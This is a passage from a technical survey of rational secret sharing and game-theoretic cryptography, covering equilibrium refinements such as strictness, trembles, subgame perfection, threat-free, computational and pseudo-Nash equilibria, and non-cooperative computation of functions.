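$$U > \beta U^+ + (1-\beta)\,U_{\text{random}}.$$

With ten equally likely secrets and utilities of 5, 3 and 0, a blind guess is worth 0.5, and $\beta$ must be below about 0.56. With $\beta = 0.5$, the players need three iterations on average, including the one for the signal. The method extends to larger groups and does not need a broadcast channel. Fuchsbauer and colleagues also adapted it to networks that may delay messages arbitrarily, as long as every message eventually arrives.

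The method still requires the designer to know the players' utilities, and its guarantee covers only players who cannot break the cryptography. It also requires that the players have no way to recognize the secret. If the secret is a decryption key and Alice has an old encrypted file, she can test each value as it arrives and quit as soon as one works. Fuchsbauer and colleagues note that no protocol without simultaneous channels can avoid this problem. The requirement rules out many ordinary secrets, since people often split a key because it opens something they already have.

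Quitting early can also mislead the other player. If Alice stops in iteration 4, Bob outputs the value from iteration 3, which is random. If Alice is Bob's rival, she might care more about sending him to dig in the wrong place than about finding the treasure. Asharov and Lindell observed that all the known protocols for ordinary channels had this weakness, and proved that a designer can prevent the attack only if they know how much it is worth to the attacker. A designer who knows this can have the dealer secretly tell Bob that certain iterations are fake, so that he outputs nothing if Alice quits in one of them. Alice does not know which iterations are fake, so if there are enough of them, the attack is not worth the risk.

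### A few honest players

A small number of honest players can make much of this machinery unnecessary. *Fairness with an Honest Minority and a Rational Majority* (Ong, Parkes and colleagues, 2009) studies groups in which most players are rational but each has some chance of being honest. Suppose 100 people hold shares and any 51 can recover the secret. The first 50 broadcast their shares. The other 50 then broadcast theirs, but they are all supposed to stay silent if anyone in the first group refused.

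Nobody in the first group can recover the secret without help from the second. If Dave is in the first group and refuses to broadcast, the honest players in the second group will keep quiet and he will probably learn nothing. If the whole first group broadcasts, a selfish player in the second group can work out the secret and may keep quiet, but one honest player there is enough to inform everyone. If each player has a 10% chance of being honest, the chance that the second group has no honest member is $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.5%.

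The protocol takes two rounds on an ordinary broadcast channel. In this example, the designer needs to know only that each player values learning the secret about half a percent more than they mind everyone else learning it. Cleve's theorem does not apply because it assumes a single attacker who controls all the dishonest parties, while each selfish player here decides alone.

Ong and colleagues prefer this small chance of failure to an approximate equilibrium. They ask why players would trust each other not to deviate if deviating can bring a small gain. This is a fair question, because in Kol and Naor's scheme for ordinary channels, Bob already has the secret when he gets the chance to forge an entry and loses nothing by trying. But the attempt almost always fails, and Alice then gets the correct secret, so the damage is slight in this case.

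Honest players help only if enough of them speak late, in the second group. If recovering the secret took all 100 shares, that group would have only one person, and the protocol would fail 90% of the time. Ong and colleagues also do not consider players who coordinate their deviations, and they say their theorem is far from something one would want to implement as it stands.

### Do the players want to keep others out?

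Desmedt and Slinko question the preferences that Halpern and Teague assume players have. Those preferences fit heirs who each hold part of a treasure map, because each additional person who finds the treasure reduces the others' portions. Other uses of secret sharing produce something the whole group enjoys, and nobody gains by keeping others out.

The main example is a threshold signature. A company splits its signing key among several executives, and a certain number of them must use their shares to sign a document. They never reconstruct the key, which would mean nothing to them. Each executive cares whether the company signs and how much trouble or responsibility taking part brings. Suppose there are five executives, any three can sign, a signature is worth 10 to each of them, and taking part reduces an executive's payoff by 1. If exactly three take part, they get 9 each and the other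 two get 10 each. A participant who dropped out would go from 9 to 0, and a fourth who joined would go from 10 to 9, so participation by any three is a Nash equilibrium. It is also an equilibrium for nobody to take part, because a single volunteer would get −1 instead of 0.

These equilibria survive the deletion of weakly dominated strategies without fake iterations or hidden endings. The executives' difficulty is agreeing on which three will do the work. The company may also want an executive to refuse. If the document is harmful, withholding a share serves the threshold's purpose, and a protocol that rewarded everyone for signing would undermine it.

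The objection is less convincing for decryption. If the executives use shares of a key to read an incoming message, one of them might profit from being the only reader. Desmedt and Slinko agree that Halpern and Teague's problem then returns unless the executives send their partial results to a trusted combiner. Desmedt and Slinko see no advantage in being the last to sign, but this depends on what the signature does. Suppose two firms must both sign before a payment can leave a shared account. If one sends its partial signature first, the other can complete the signature privately and wait to see whether the payment is still in its interest.

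## Fragile equilibria and empty threats

Suppose Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave hold shares of a secret that any three shares can recover. It is a Nash equilibrium for all four to broadcast their shares, but also for all four to stay silent, since one player broadcasting alone would not let anyone recover the secret. Players might abandon a protocol that is a Nash equilibrium if they slightly doubt that the others will follow it, and they might not carry out the punishments it relies on. Game theorists and cryptographers have proposed several stronger requirements to address these problems.

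### A bad strategy that survives deletion

Halpern and Teague required strategies to survive iterated deletion in order to rule out the one-round broadcast, in which silence weakly dominates broadcasting. Kol and Naor found that almost the same behaviour survives deletion in a longer game. In this game, the dealer issues fresh shares every round, forever, and each of the four players can broadcast or stay silent. A player following Kol and Naor's counterexample, which they call talk-once, broadcasts in the first round and stays silent afterwards. If all four do this, everyone learns the secret in the first round, but Alice has no more reason to broadcast than in the one-round version.

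Talk-once can be eliminated only if some alternative is at least as good for Alice whatever the others do. Permanent silence does not dominate talk-once in this way. Bob, Carol and Dave might stay silent in the first round, then broadcast in the second if Alice broadcast in the first, and otherwise never broadcast. Alice would then learn the secret by playing talk-once but not by staying silent.

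Kol and Naor call such a joint strategy of the other players a "savior" and show how to construct one against any alternative. The others follow a script up to the first round in which the alternative would have Alice act differently from talk-once. Then they reward her if she followed talk-once and punish her if she didn't. The reward is the secret if she doesn't know it yet, but if she knows it and some of the others don't, the reward is that those players never learn it.

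The saviors can protect talk-once in later steps only if they survive deletion too. They do, because Kol and Naor's proof covers every non-random strategy that depends only on who has broadcast so far, including the saviors. Each of these strategies has saviors among the others, so deletion never removes any of them. The theorem applies whenever recovering the secret takes more than two shares but not all of them.

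Game theorists had already objected to iterated deletion for other reasons. According to Kol and Naor, Samuelson showed that it is not equivalent to assuming that players avoid dominated strategies, know that the others avoid them, know that the others know this, and so on, although the two seem the same. Stahl then showed that iterated deletion requires a player to treat strategies deleted early as infinitely less likely than those deleted later. It is hard to see why Alice should rank Bob's unlikely moves in this way. Katz also mentions a game in which iterated deletion makes it profitable to burn one's own money in public.

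### Making deviation costly

Kol and Naor propose strict Nash equilibrium instead. A player who deviates while everyone else follows the protocol must end up worse off. This excludes talk-once, because Alice gets the same payoff if she stays silent.

If deviating is costly, small doubts about the other players matter less. In Gordon and Katz's protocol with $\beta = 0.5$ and utilities of 5, 3 and 0, Alice gets 3 by following the protocol and expects 2.5 from withholding her share in the first iteration. Suppose she thinks there is a probability $\delta$ that Bob will do something other than follow the protocol. Withholding can then gain her at most 5, so she should still send her share if

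$$0.5(1-\delta) > 5\delta,$$

which holds for any $\delta$ below 1/11, or about 9%. With talk-once, silence costs her nothing if the others follow the protocol, so even a tiny chance that exactly one of them will fail to broadcast is enough to make silence better.

Fuchsbauer and colleagues see another advantage in allowing only one valid message at each point in their protocol. A player who can choose among several equally good messages can use the choice to send a hidden signal to an accomplice. In their protocol, the other player treats anything but the valid message as quitting.

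Strictness is often too strong a requirement, because a player who knows the secret usually does equally well by staying or leaving, whatever they send. Kol and Naor therefore compare their protocol only with strategies in which players leave as soon as they know the secret. Even with this restriction, no strict equilibrium exists in the settings that their theorem about revelation points covers. They consider strictness sufficient but not necessary for a good protocol.

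### Small mistakes by others

Katz suggests a requirement that deals with doubts directly. An equilibrium is stable with respect to trembles if there is some $\varepsilon > 0$ such that each player's strategy is still a best response when the others' behaviour differs from the plan with probability less than $\varepsilon$, whatever they do instead. A tremble might be a mistake, a network failure or an error in the designer's estimate of someone's utility. Katz gives this example:

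| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 2 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 10, 0 | 0, 0 | 100, 100 |

The pair (Top, Left) is a Nash equilibrium, since the row player gets 10 from either row and the column player prefers 2 to 0 or 1. But suppose the row player thinks there is a one in a thousand chance that the column player will choose Right, and no chance of Middle. Bottom is then better by a thousandth of 100, or 0.1, with no offsetting loss. The row player should switch however small the chance is. By contrast, (Bottom, Right) is very stable, since neither player would want to switch unless they thought the other was about 99% likely to do something else.

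Stability allows an alternative to tie with the recommended strategy only if the alternative is never better, whatever the others do. Staying silent ties with broadcasting when all three other parties broadcast, but is better when exactly two of them do. Katz concludes that stability rules out both the one-round broadcast and talk-once, while the protocols of Halpern and Teague and of Gordon and Katz appear to satisfy it.

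Some games have no stable equilibrium. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match while the other wins if they differ. The only equilibrium is for both to choose heads or tails with equal probability. If one player is even slightly more likely to show heads, the other should stop randomizing. For the same reason, the game has no strict equilibrium. Katz knew of no general conditions that guarantee a stable equilibrium.

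Stability also requires only that some positive $\varepsilon$ exist, which is of little use if $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and the network loses one message in a thousand. And a mistake by Bob can change what Alice should do in private. If he might accidentally send her his whole share, she should be ready to use it. Fuchsbauer and colleagues therefore require only that she outwardly follow the protocol until he deviates.

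### Threats that nobody would carry out

Some equilibria depend on what a player promises to do in a situation that never comes up. In another of Katz's examples, a seller announces a high or low price and a buyer then decides whether to buy. The seller's payoff comes first:

| | Buy | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| **High price** | 10, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Low price** | 5, 6 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the buyer vows to refuse the high price and accept the low one. A seller who believes this will charge the low price, since 5 is better than 0. The buyer then gets 6, their best possible payoff, and neither party gains by deviating alone. But the vow is an empty threat, because if the seller charged the high price anyway, the buyer would get 1 by buying and 0 by refusing, and so would buy.

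Iterated deletion excludes this equilibrium, because buying at either price weakly dominates the vow. Strictness and stability do not, at least in the versions that Kol and Naor, and also Katz, use for games with several rounds. Those versions ignore differences in what players would do at points they never reach when everyone follows the plan.

The usual remedy is subgame perfection, which requires the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onward, including points that nobody is supposed to reach. Here it leaves only one equilibrium, in which the seller charges the high price and the buyer would buy at either price.

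Catonini (2019), in *Self enforcing Agreements*, doubts that subgame perfection identifies the threats people believe. People rarely break an agreement by accident, and someone who breaks it on purpose probably does not expect the others to react as planned. In Catonini's view, a threat is credible if it is a best response to what the deviator may be planning to do next. But subgame perfection accepts a threat that both sides will switch to an equilibrium the deviator dislikes, even if the deviation suggests that the deviator does not intend to switch.

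### Why cryptography cannot use subgame perfection directly

*Sequential Rationality in Cryptographic Protocols* (Gradwohl, Livne and Rosen, 2010) uses a guessing game to explain a more basic difficulty. Alice chooses a string $x$ and sends Bob $f(x)$, where $f$ is a one-way permutation, a one-to-one scrambling of strings that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Bob wins if he guesses $x$. For players with limited computing power, it is an equilibrium for Alice to choose at random and Bob to guess at random, because no efficient program would give him a noticeably better chance.

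Subgame perfection requires Bob's strategy to be optimal after every possible message. But for any particular message, a short program can win by having the right answer written into it. So random guessing is never optimal, and no efficient program is optimal after every message.

Gradwohl and colleagues show that it is not enough for a strategy to do as well as any fixed program after almost every message. They add a rule to the guessing game. If both players send a string of zeros, each gets 2, and if only one of them does, each gets −2. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets −1. Suppose both plan to choose at random among the other strings, which gives Alice almost 1 on average. She would do better to send zeros, because Bob would then get 2 by answering with zeros and −2 by keeping to his plan. His plan is an empty threat, but the condition allows it because the threat concerns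 only one of an enormous number of messages.

### Threat-free equilibrium

Gradwohl and colleagues observe that a player can play badly without threatening anyone. Alice is glad that Bob cannot undo $f$, so his failure does not deter her.

A threat-free Nash equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which no player faces an empty threat at any point. A player faces an empty threat at a given point if some deviation there would leave them better off than keeping to the plan, assuming that play after that point is free of empty threats in both cases. The definition refers to later empty threats, but it is not circular because an analyst can start at the last move, which nobody reacts to, and work backward.

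In Katz's example, the seller faces an empty threat. If the seller charges the high price, the buyer does best to buy, which gives the seller 10 instead of 5. In an extended version of the game, the seller can also offer damaged goods, which would bring the seller 2 and the buyer 3 if the buyer took them. In one equilibrium of this extended game, the seller charges the high price for sound goods, and the buyer plans to buy these at either price but to refuse damaged ones. Refusing damaged goods would be a mistake, so the equilibrium is not subgame perfect. It is still threat-free, because the seller would not offer damaged goods even to a buyer willing to take them.

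For cryptographic protocols, Gradwohl and colleagues ignore gains of up to a small $\varepsilon$ and allow only programs that break the cryptography with probability at most $\varepsilon$. They look for threats in whole rounds rather than after single messages, because many threats, each too small to count, could add up.

They apply the definition to Blum's coin-flipping protocol. Alice commits to a random bit, as if sealing it in an envelope, so Bob cannot read it and she cannot change it. Bob then announces a bit. If the bits differ, Alice opens the envelope and wins; otherwise she quits and Bob wins. This is matching pennies without simultaneous moves. The protocol is threat-free, as is every Nash equilibrium of a two-player game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss.

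Coin flips can also replace a mediator. Katz gives a game in which Alice chooses the row and Bob the column:

| | C′ | D′ |
|---|---|---|
| **C** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **D** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Both (C, D′) and (D, C′) are Nash equilibria. A mediator could toss a fair coin to choose between them, giving each player 2 on average. In Gradwohl and colleagues' protocol, Alice and Bob toss the coin themselves. Alice commits to a bit, Bob announces one, and the exclusive-or of the two determines which equilibrium they play. Alice learns the result first and could refuse to open her commitment if the result favours Bob. The players therefore agree that if either quits, they will play the equilibrium that is worst for the quitter. For Alice this is (C, D′), which gives her 1, the same payoff she would have received by opening her commitment.

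In an earlier protocol by Dodis, Halevi and Rabin, a player punished a quitter with whatever action hurt the quitter most, even if it also hurt the punisher. Katz noted that this usually fails subgame perfection. In the newer protocol, the punishment is itself a Nash equilibrium, so neither player gains by departing from it while the other follows it.

Catonini's objection still applies. Suppose Alice quits and then plays D. If Bob expects this, he should play C′, which gives him 1 instead of 0 and gives her 3. When the coin has gone against her, this gamble is worthwhile if she thinks the chance that he will play C′ is more than one in three. Gradwohl and colleagues argue that Bob can still expect her to play C. The two players move simultaneously, so he cannot react to a switch to D, and switching gains her nothing if he plays D′ as agreed. But if she quit on purpose, he has some reason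 to think that she expects him to play C′.

The method covers only mediators who choose among Nash equilibria, and only when no other mixture of those equilibria would make both players better off. This leaves out some of the most useful mediators, who can achieve payoffs that no mixture of Nash equilibria provides. Gradwohl and colleagues also limit their definition to two players who take turns, except for a possible simultaneous move at the end, so the definition does not cover protocols that use simultaneous broadcast throughout, such as Gordon and Katz's.

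### Choosing a requirement

| Requirement | What the designer gains | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Nobody gains by deviating alone | Players may be indifferent, and threats may be empty |
| Survival of iterated deletion | Players have no dominated strategy to discard | Bad strategies such as talk-once survive |
| Strict Nash equilibrium | Deviating from the expected play is costly | Many settings have no such equilibrium, and threats may be empty |
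| Stability with respect to trembles | Players ignore small enough doubts about each other | The tolerated doubt may be tiny, and threats may be empty |
| Subgame perfection | Punishments are in equilibrium at every point | Protocols that rely on hard problems fail the test |
| Threat-free equilibrium | Empty threats deter nobody, and the protocol can use cryptography | The definition covers only two players who mostly take turns |

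## Equilibrium for players with limited computing power

Game theorists usually assume that players have unlimited computing power. Cryptography works only against players with limited time, because someone with unlimited time can try every key. Even players with limited time have a negligible chance of guessing the right key. Threat-free equilibrium accounts for both the time limit and the chance of a lucky guess, but it applies only to games between two players who mostly take turns. Other definitions cover more games, and they differ on what a player should do with a negligible chance of guessing correctly.

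### The best response includes an attack

Psomas and colleagues use a guessing game to explain the problem. Alice commits to a string of $\kappa$ bits, where $\kappa$ is the security parameter, and Bob tries to guess it. He gets 1 if he guesses the whole string and −1 otherwise. If the commitment revealed nothing about the string and Alice could not change it afterward, both would choose their strings at random, and Bob would win with probability $2^{-\kappa}$.

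A real commitment is a number that Alice computes from her string and some random bits. If each number fits only one string, Bob can find hers by trying every combination of string and random bits. If he has time to try only a few, he still does slightly better than by guessing. He loses nothing by trying, so his best response always includes an attack, and choosing at random is not a Nash equilibrium. This remains true if Bob is restricted to efficient programs, because an efficient program can also try a few combinations.

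Computational Nash equilibrium solves this by ignoring very small gains. In the version that Katz gives, each player chooses a randomized program whose running time is polynomial in $\kappa$. The programs $M = (M_1, \dots, M_n)$ are a computational Nash equilibrium if, for every player $i$ and every efficient alternative $M_i'$, there is a negligible function $\varepsilon$ such that

$$u_i(\kappa, M_i', M_{-i}) - u_i(\kappa, M) \le \varepsilon(\kappa).$$

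In the guessing game, winning is worth 2 more to Bob than losing. If an attack raises his chance of winning by $\delta$, he gains $2\delta$ on average. A secure commitment makes $\delta$ negligible for every efficient attack, so choosing at random is a computational Nash equilibrium.

Katz knew of no general conditions under which such equilibria exist. According to Psomas and colleagues, Halpern, Pass and Seeman later found a way to construct some of them. The method starts from a Nash equilibrium of an ideal game with unbreakable cryptography. If every efficient deviation in the real game has a counterpart in the ideal game with indistinguishable results, the equilibrium carries over to the real game.

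### Unravelling from a round nobody reaches

Kol and Naor object that ignoring small gains hides a serious problem. The secret-sharing protocols that replace the dealer with cryptography have no limit on the number of rounds, so there is a tiny chance that they run long enough for the players to break the encryption used in the first round, which protects everyone's shares. Say breaking it takes $b$ rounds.

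Before round $b$, Alice sends her share because Bob would otherwise stop cooperating and she would never learn the secret. In round $b$ this punishment no longer deters her, since she can decrypt the shares herself. Nobody cooperates in round $b$, so round $b-1$ is effectively the last, and the players have no reason to cooperate then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first, as it does in protocols with a known time limit.

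Kol and Naor's remedy is everlasting equilibrium, which requires that following the protocol remain an equilibrium after every history that can occur when everyone follows it. An exact Nash equilibrium always has this property, because a player who could gain at some reachable point could plan to do so from the start. An approximate equilibrium may not have it. Suppose a player who follows the strategy gives up 900 units of utility at a point that players reach once in a million games. The average loss is only 0.0009, so the strategy can still count as an equilibrium under a definition that ignores gains below 0.001.

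Kol and Naor's own scheme, in which players hold lists of unpredictable length, is an everlasting equilibrium. The messages from earlier iterations are random and reveal nothing about the secret, even to someone with unlimited computing power, so players who reach the millionth iteration have the same reason to cooperate as they had in the first. Katz explains that Kol and Naor later gave a definition that does allow cryptography, in which the players' computing time can grow with the number of rounds already played. This definition still requires the protocol to be an equilibrium at every point it can reach, however unlikely.

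Katz objects that this requirement rules out protocols that seem rational to follow. In Gordon and Katz's protocol with $\beta = 0.5$, the chance of still playing after $b$ iterations is $2^{-b}$. If breaking the encryption takes $2^{100}$ iterations, the players get that far with probability one in $2^{2^{100}}$, so Alice loses almost nothing by not planning for it. To stop cooperating in the first round, she would have to expect Bob to stop in the second because he expects her to stop in the third, and so on through $2^{100}$ steps. Players who ignore gains this small have no reason to begin this chain of reasoning.

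Kol and Naor consider the unravelling as serious here as in ordinary game theory, because backward induction turns a very rare event into a failure in round one. But players of a ten-round repeated game do reach round ten, whereas the argument about encryption depends entirely on what players would do in a round they will almost certainly never reach.

The same reply works for a protocol that really does stop. Take Halpern and Teague's protocol for three players with $\alpha = 1/3$, and have everyone quit after $\kappa$ iterations. With utilities of 5, 3 and 0, withholding a share pays only in the last few iterations. A player who plans to withhold in the last one gains an average of

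$$2 \cdot \frac{1}{27} \cdot \left(\frac{26}{27}\right)^{\kappa-1},$$

because the players must get that far and all three coins must then come up 1. For 1,000 iterations this is less than $10^{-17}$. The shortened protocol is not a Nash equilibrium, but it is a computational Nash equilibrium for these utilities.

### Making players pay for computation

Guessing a key is worth trying only if the computation doesn't reduce the player's utility. Halpern and Pass (2014) develop a theory in which it does in *Algorithmic Rationality*, building on their earlier *Game Theory with Costly Computation* (2008). Each player chooses a program, and a complexity function assigns a number to every program and input. The number can represent running time, memory or the effort of finding a better program. A player's utility depends on these numbers as well as on everyone's actions.

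They begin with a player who must decide whether a large number is prime. A correct answer earns \$2, a wrong one costs \$1,000, and declining to answer earns \$1. In ordinary game theory, the player should work out the answer however large the number is. If computing costs money, the player should decline once finding the answer would cost more than the extra \$1 for a correct answer.

Computation costs can also stop backward induction. In Halpern and Pass's version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 3 each if both cooperate and −3 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets −5. They play $N$ rounds, and the payoff in round $m$ is discounted by a factor of $\delta^m$. If computation is free, backward induction makes both players defect in every round.

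Now suppose both players use tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move. Each player sees that move before choosing, so a program for tit for tat needs no memory. The best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate until the last round and then defect, which gains 2 in that round, or $2\delta^N$ after discounting. But a program must count the rounds to do this, which takes memory. If using memory reduces a player's utility by at least $2\delta^N$, defecting in the last round brings no net gain.

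With $\delta = 0.9$ and a memory charge of 0.02, this holds for games of 44 rounds or more. Defecting earlier gains 2 but loses at least 6 in the next round, when the opponent retaliates. A player without memory could defect at random, hoping to do so in the last round, but they are at least as likely to defect in an earlier one first. Tit for tat is therefore a Nash equilibrium, and both players cooperate throughout. To test this explanation, Halpern and Pass suggest showing people a counter of the remaining rounds and seeing whether they behave differently.

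Subtracting the effort of computing from a player's payoff would also answer Kol and Naor's objection. Breaking the encryption takes an enormous number of steps, so if each step lowers the payoff even slightly, the total loss exceeds anything the secret could be worth. Halpern and Pass give a similar justification for approximate equilibria. If players can download the recommended program from a web page but have to write any other program themselves, they have no reason to switch for a gain smaller than the effort of writing it. Including that effort in the payoffs turns the approximate equilibrium into an exact one.

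Some games in which computation lowers a player's payoff have no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that using a program that always makes the same move lowers the payoff by 1, and using one that randomizes lowers it by 2. Whatever the opponent does, some fixed move does at least as well as randomizing before these deductions and has the smaller deduction, so neither player randomizes. But if both play fixed moves, at least one would do better by switching to another move. Halpern and Pass show that if randomizing carries no extra deduction, equilibria exist under fairly broad conditions.

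They also concede that an analyst can make any computable strategy an equilibrium by assuming that switching away from it lowers a player's payoff enough. They consider this realistic, because people do stay with strategies they know are not the best. A protocol designer must also estimate players' computing costs, because an attack may be worthwhile only for a player with cheap computing. The basic model also assumes that players already know how much running each program lowers their payoff, and that they can work out which program is best without any such loss.

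### Comparing averages over sampled games

Psomas and colleagues leave computation free and change how players compare strategies. Suppose someone plays the game $m$ times following the protocol and $m$ times using some deviation, while the others follow the protocol each time. Let $\bar U$ and $\bar U'$ be the average payoffs. The protocol is an $(m,\varepsilon)$-pseudo-Nash equilibrium if, for every player and every deviation,

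$$\Pr[\bar U' \ge \bar U] - \Pr[\bar U \ge \bar U'] \le \varepsilon.$$

Deviating may come out ahead only slightly more often than following the protocol does. In the full definition, $m$ is polynomial in $\kappa$, and for any chosen polynomial, the analyst must be able to make the difference smaller than one over that polynomial when $\kappa$ is large.

Psomas and colleagues considered requiring only that no efficient test can distinguish a strategy's payoffs from those of an equilibrium. But a test can easily distinguish a fair bet of 1 from a fair bet of 10, even though both have an expected value of zero and are therefore equally good when compared by their averages.

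In a game with fixed, bounded payoffs, pseudo-Nash equilibrium is the same as Nash equilibrium, because the averages approach the expected payoffs as $m$ grows. The two can differ when payoffs grow with $\kappa$. Suppose following the protocol pays 0 or 2 with equal probability, while deviating pays $2^{2\kappa}$ with probability $2^{-\kappa}$ and otherwise nothing. The expected payoffs are 1 and $2^\kappa$, so a player who maximizes expected utility deviates. But if $\kappa$ is 100, the chance of getting the large payoff even once in a million games is less than one in $10^{24}$. Deviating will almost certainly average 0, so it does not rule out a pseudo-Nash equilibrium.

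A second version of the guessing game has payoffs of this kind. Bob now gets $2^\ell$ for guessing $\ell$ bits correctly, and Alice loses the same amount. Each random guess has an even chance of doubling his payoff, so his expected payoff is $(3/2)^\kappa$. This is 3.375 for three bits and about $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ for 128 bits.

If Bob breaks the commitment, he gets the full $2^{128}$. Suppose an attack succeeds with probability $2^{-\kappa/4}$. This probability is negligible as $\kappa$ grows, so the attack is consistent with the usual definition of security. At 128 bits the probability is about one in four billion, but the prize is so large that the attack adds $2^{96}$ to Bob's expected payoff, more than two million times what he expects from guessing at random. Choosing at random is therefore not a computational Nash equilibrium. It is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, because Bob would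 probably not see the attack succeed even once in a million games, and success becomes rarer as the strings get longer.

### An auction that goes wrong

In the guessing game, a player attacks the cryptography but otherwise plays normally. Psomas and colleagues' auction example shows that such an attack can also change what players do openly. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder gets the item but pays the second-highest bid. Bidding what the item is worth to you is normally the best strategy, whatever the others do. The example adds a reward $R$ for finding out who values the item most, perhaps because knowing this helps in later auctions. A bidder receives the reward with a probability equal to their advantage over a random guess.

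The bidders submit sealed bids, and the auctioneer publishes them, still sealed, in shuffled order. The auctioneer then opens only the second-highest bid, to prove that the price is right. Suppose there are ten bidders and the item is worth 50 to Alice, 80 to Bob, 100 to Carol and less than 80 to everyone else. If all bid truthfully, Carol wins and pays 80, and the auctioneer opens Bob's bid. Alice would gain little by undoing the shuffle, since she would learn only that Bob came second.

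If Alice bids 1,000 instead, she wins and pays 100, losing 50. But the opened bid is now Carol's, and if Alice can undo the shuffle, she learns that Carol values the item most. She can't undo a truly random shuffle, but a real auctioneer would use a pseudorandom one, which an efficient attacker can undo only with a negligible advantage. If Alice's advantage is one in a billion, overbidding is better than bidding truthfully once $R$ exceeds 50 billion. The item then goes to someone who values it half as much as Carol does.

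Truthful bidding is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium. If Alice sampled a polynomial number of auctions, she would see herself losing 50 each time and would almost never see the attack help her.

Psomas and colleagues also apply their definition to the shortened version of Halpern and Teague's protocol. They set a player's utility at $2^{\kappa+1}+2$ for learning the secret alone, $2^\kappa$ if everyone learns it and 1 if nobody does. With these utilities, a player who withholds in the last iteration gains an amount that grows roughly like $(52/27)^\kappa$, so the protocol is no longer a computational Nash equilibrium. Their proof compares everyone stopping early with everyone continuing, which is not a deviation by one player, but the last-iteration deviation leads to the same conclusion. The protocol is still a pseudo-Nash equilibrium, because players almost never reach the last iteration.

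These examples depend on payoffs that grow about as fast as the chance of success shrinks. A secret does not usually become more valuable because someone protects it with a longer key. If payoffs stay bounded, computational Nash equilibrium already handles the guessing game. If they do grow that large, a player who maximizes expected utility has good reason to try the attack. Pseudo-Nash equilibrium describes players who ignore such tiny chances of success, and who would also ignore an equally unlikely disaster. Psomas and colleagues suggest that it may fit people who can imagine only a limited number of plays, and may be related to prospect theory, a psychological account of how people make risky choices.

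### Replacing ideal cryptography with real cryptography

Psomas and colleagues' main result is a theorem about games with ideal components, such as perfect envelopes and perfectly random shuffles. They prove that if a set of strategies is a pseudo-Nash equilibrium of the ideal game, it remains one when a secure protocol replaces each ideal component. The theorem is useful even when payoffs are ordinary, because an economist can analyze the ideal game and leave the real versions of its components to a cryptographer.

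The proof starts by assuming that some player can noticeably improve their average payoff by deviating in the real game. Because the protocol is secure, a simulator can turn this deviation into one in the ideal game with indistinguishable results. Anyone can compute the payoffs efficiently from the results, so the payoffs are indistinguishable too. If the average payoffs differed noticeably between the two games, comparing sampled averages would be an efficient way to tell the games apart. The simulated deviation must therefore also noticeably improve the player's average payoff in the ideal game, which contradicts the assumption that the original strategies were an equilibrium there.

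Psomas and colleagues restrict the replacement to protocols whose security rests on assumptions about the state of the world. Those assumptions can still prove false, for instance if AI systems find faster attacks. The restriction excludes protocols that need an honest majority, because the ideal game would leave out each player's choice of whether to follow the protocol.

They illustrate this with miners, who maintain a blockchain by adding blocks of transactions. Suppose a miner earns 10 for finishing a task quickly and 3 for finishing it slowly, but working quickly costs 9. With an ideal ledger that always records the correct time, the miner works slowly, because that leaves 3 and working quickly leaves only 1. In some real blockchains, miners can manipulate the timestamps, so the miner can work slowly, report an early finish and keep 10.

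Psomas and colleagues acknowledge that the example relies on a simplified ledger. An ideal ledger that let miners adjust timestamps would have predicted the cheating. The formal theorem is also less strict than their restriction, because it requires security against only one deviating party. A protocol designed for an honest majority can provide that when there are at least three parties. The theorem would then show that no miner gains noticeably by deviating alone, but not that most miners will follow the protocol.

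## Replacing a trusted party when players choose their inputs

In rational secret sharing, the dealer signs every share, so a player cannot submit a false one. When players compute a function of their private inputs, however, a player can follow the protocol correctly and still start from a false input, because nobody else knows the true one.

### Lying to a trusted party

Halpern and Teague use the exclusive-or to explain the problem. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol hold the bits 1, 0 and 1, and a trusted party offers to announce the exclusive-or, which is 0. If Alice reports 0 instead of 1, the trusted party announces 1. Alice knows her lie flipped the answer, so she flips it back, while Bob and Carol get the wrong answer. The lie works whatever bits the others hold.

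Lying is not always possible. In an election, the vote someone casts is their vote by definition, but colleagues may well lie to a senator who asks how they intend to vote.

Shoham and Tennenholtz (2005), in *Non-cooperative computation*, asked which functions self-interested players can compute with the help of a trusted party. As in secret sharing, each player wants above all to know the answer and would rather the others did not. A function is non-cooperatively computable if reporting true inputs is an equilibrium. For functions of bits in which every player's bit sometimes matters, they proved that this equilibrium exists unless the function is reversible or dominated. A function is reversible if flipping some player's bit always changes the result, as in the exclusive-or. It is dominated if some player can hold an input that settles the result alone, as in the AND of two bits. If Alice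 holds 0, she knows the answer is 0 and can mislead Bob by reporting 1 whenever he holds 1.

These two conditions exclude every function of two bits that depends on both of them, because each such function is either reversible or dominated. They also exclude Yao's millionaires' problem. If fortunes range from 1 million to 10 million and Alice has 10 million, she already knows that she is at least as rich as Bob, so she may as well claim to have 1 million.

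The majority of three bits passes the test, but only if players care enough about being right. Suppose Alice holds 1, reports 0, and considers all combinations of Bob's and Carol's bits equally likely. If the trusted party announces 1, she knows this is correct. If it announces 0, her best guess is still 1. Half the time, Bob and Carol disagree and she alone is right. A quarter of the time, both hold 0 and she alone is wrong. The rest of the time, both hold 1 and everyone is right. Suppose being the only one who is right is worth 5 to her, everyone being right is worth 3, and being wrong is worth 0. Lying then earns her 3.25 on average, and telling the truth earns her 3. If being the only one who is right is worth 4 instead, lying earns only 2.75. Dodis and Rabin therefore state the theorem for players who would not risk even the smallest chance of a wrong answer to mislead the others.

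### Players who also care about privacy

Players may also want to keep their own inputs private or discover other people's. McGrew, Porter and Shoham, in *Towards a General Theory of Non-Cooperative Computation*, call these wishes privacy and voyeurism, and add them to correctness and exclusivity. They assume that all players rank the four wishes in the same order, that no gain in a lower wish makes up for a loss in a higher one, and that one player's input reveals nothing about another's. The 24 possible orders reduce to four cases:

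| Order of the wishes | Functions for which truth-telling is an equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Exclusivity above correctness | None |
| Correctness first | Those that are neither reversible nor dominated |
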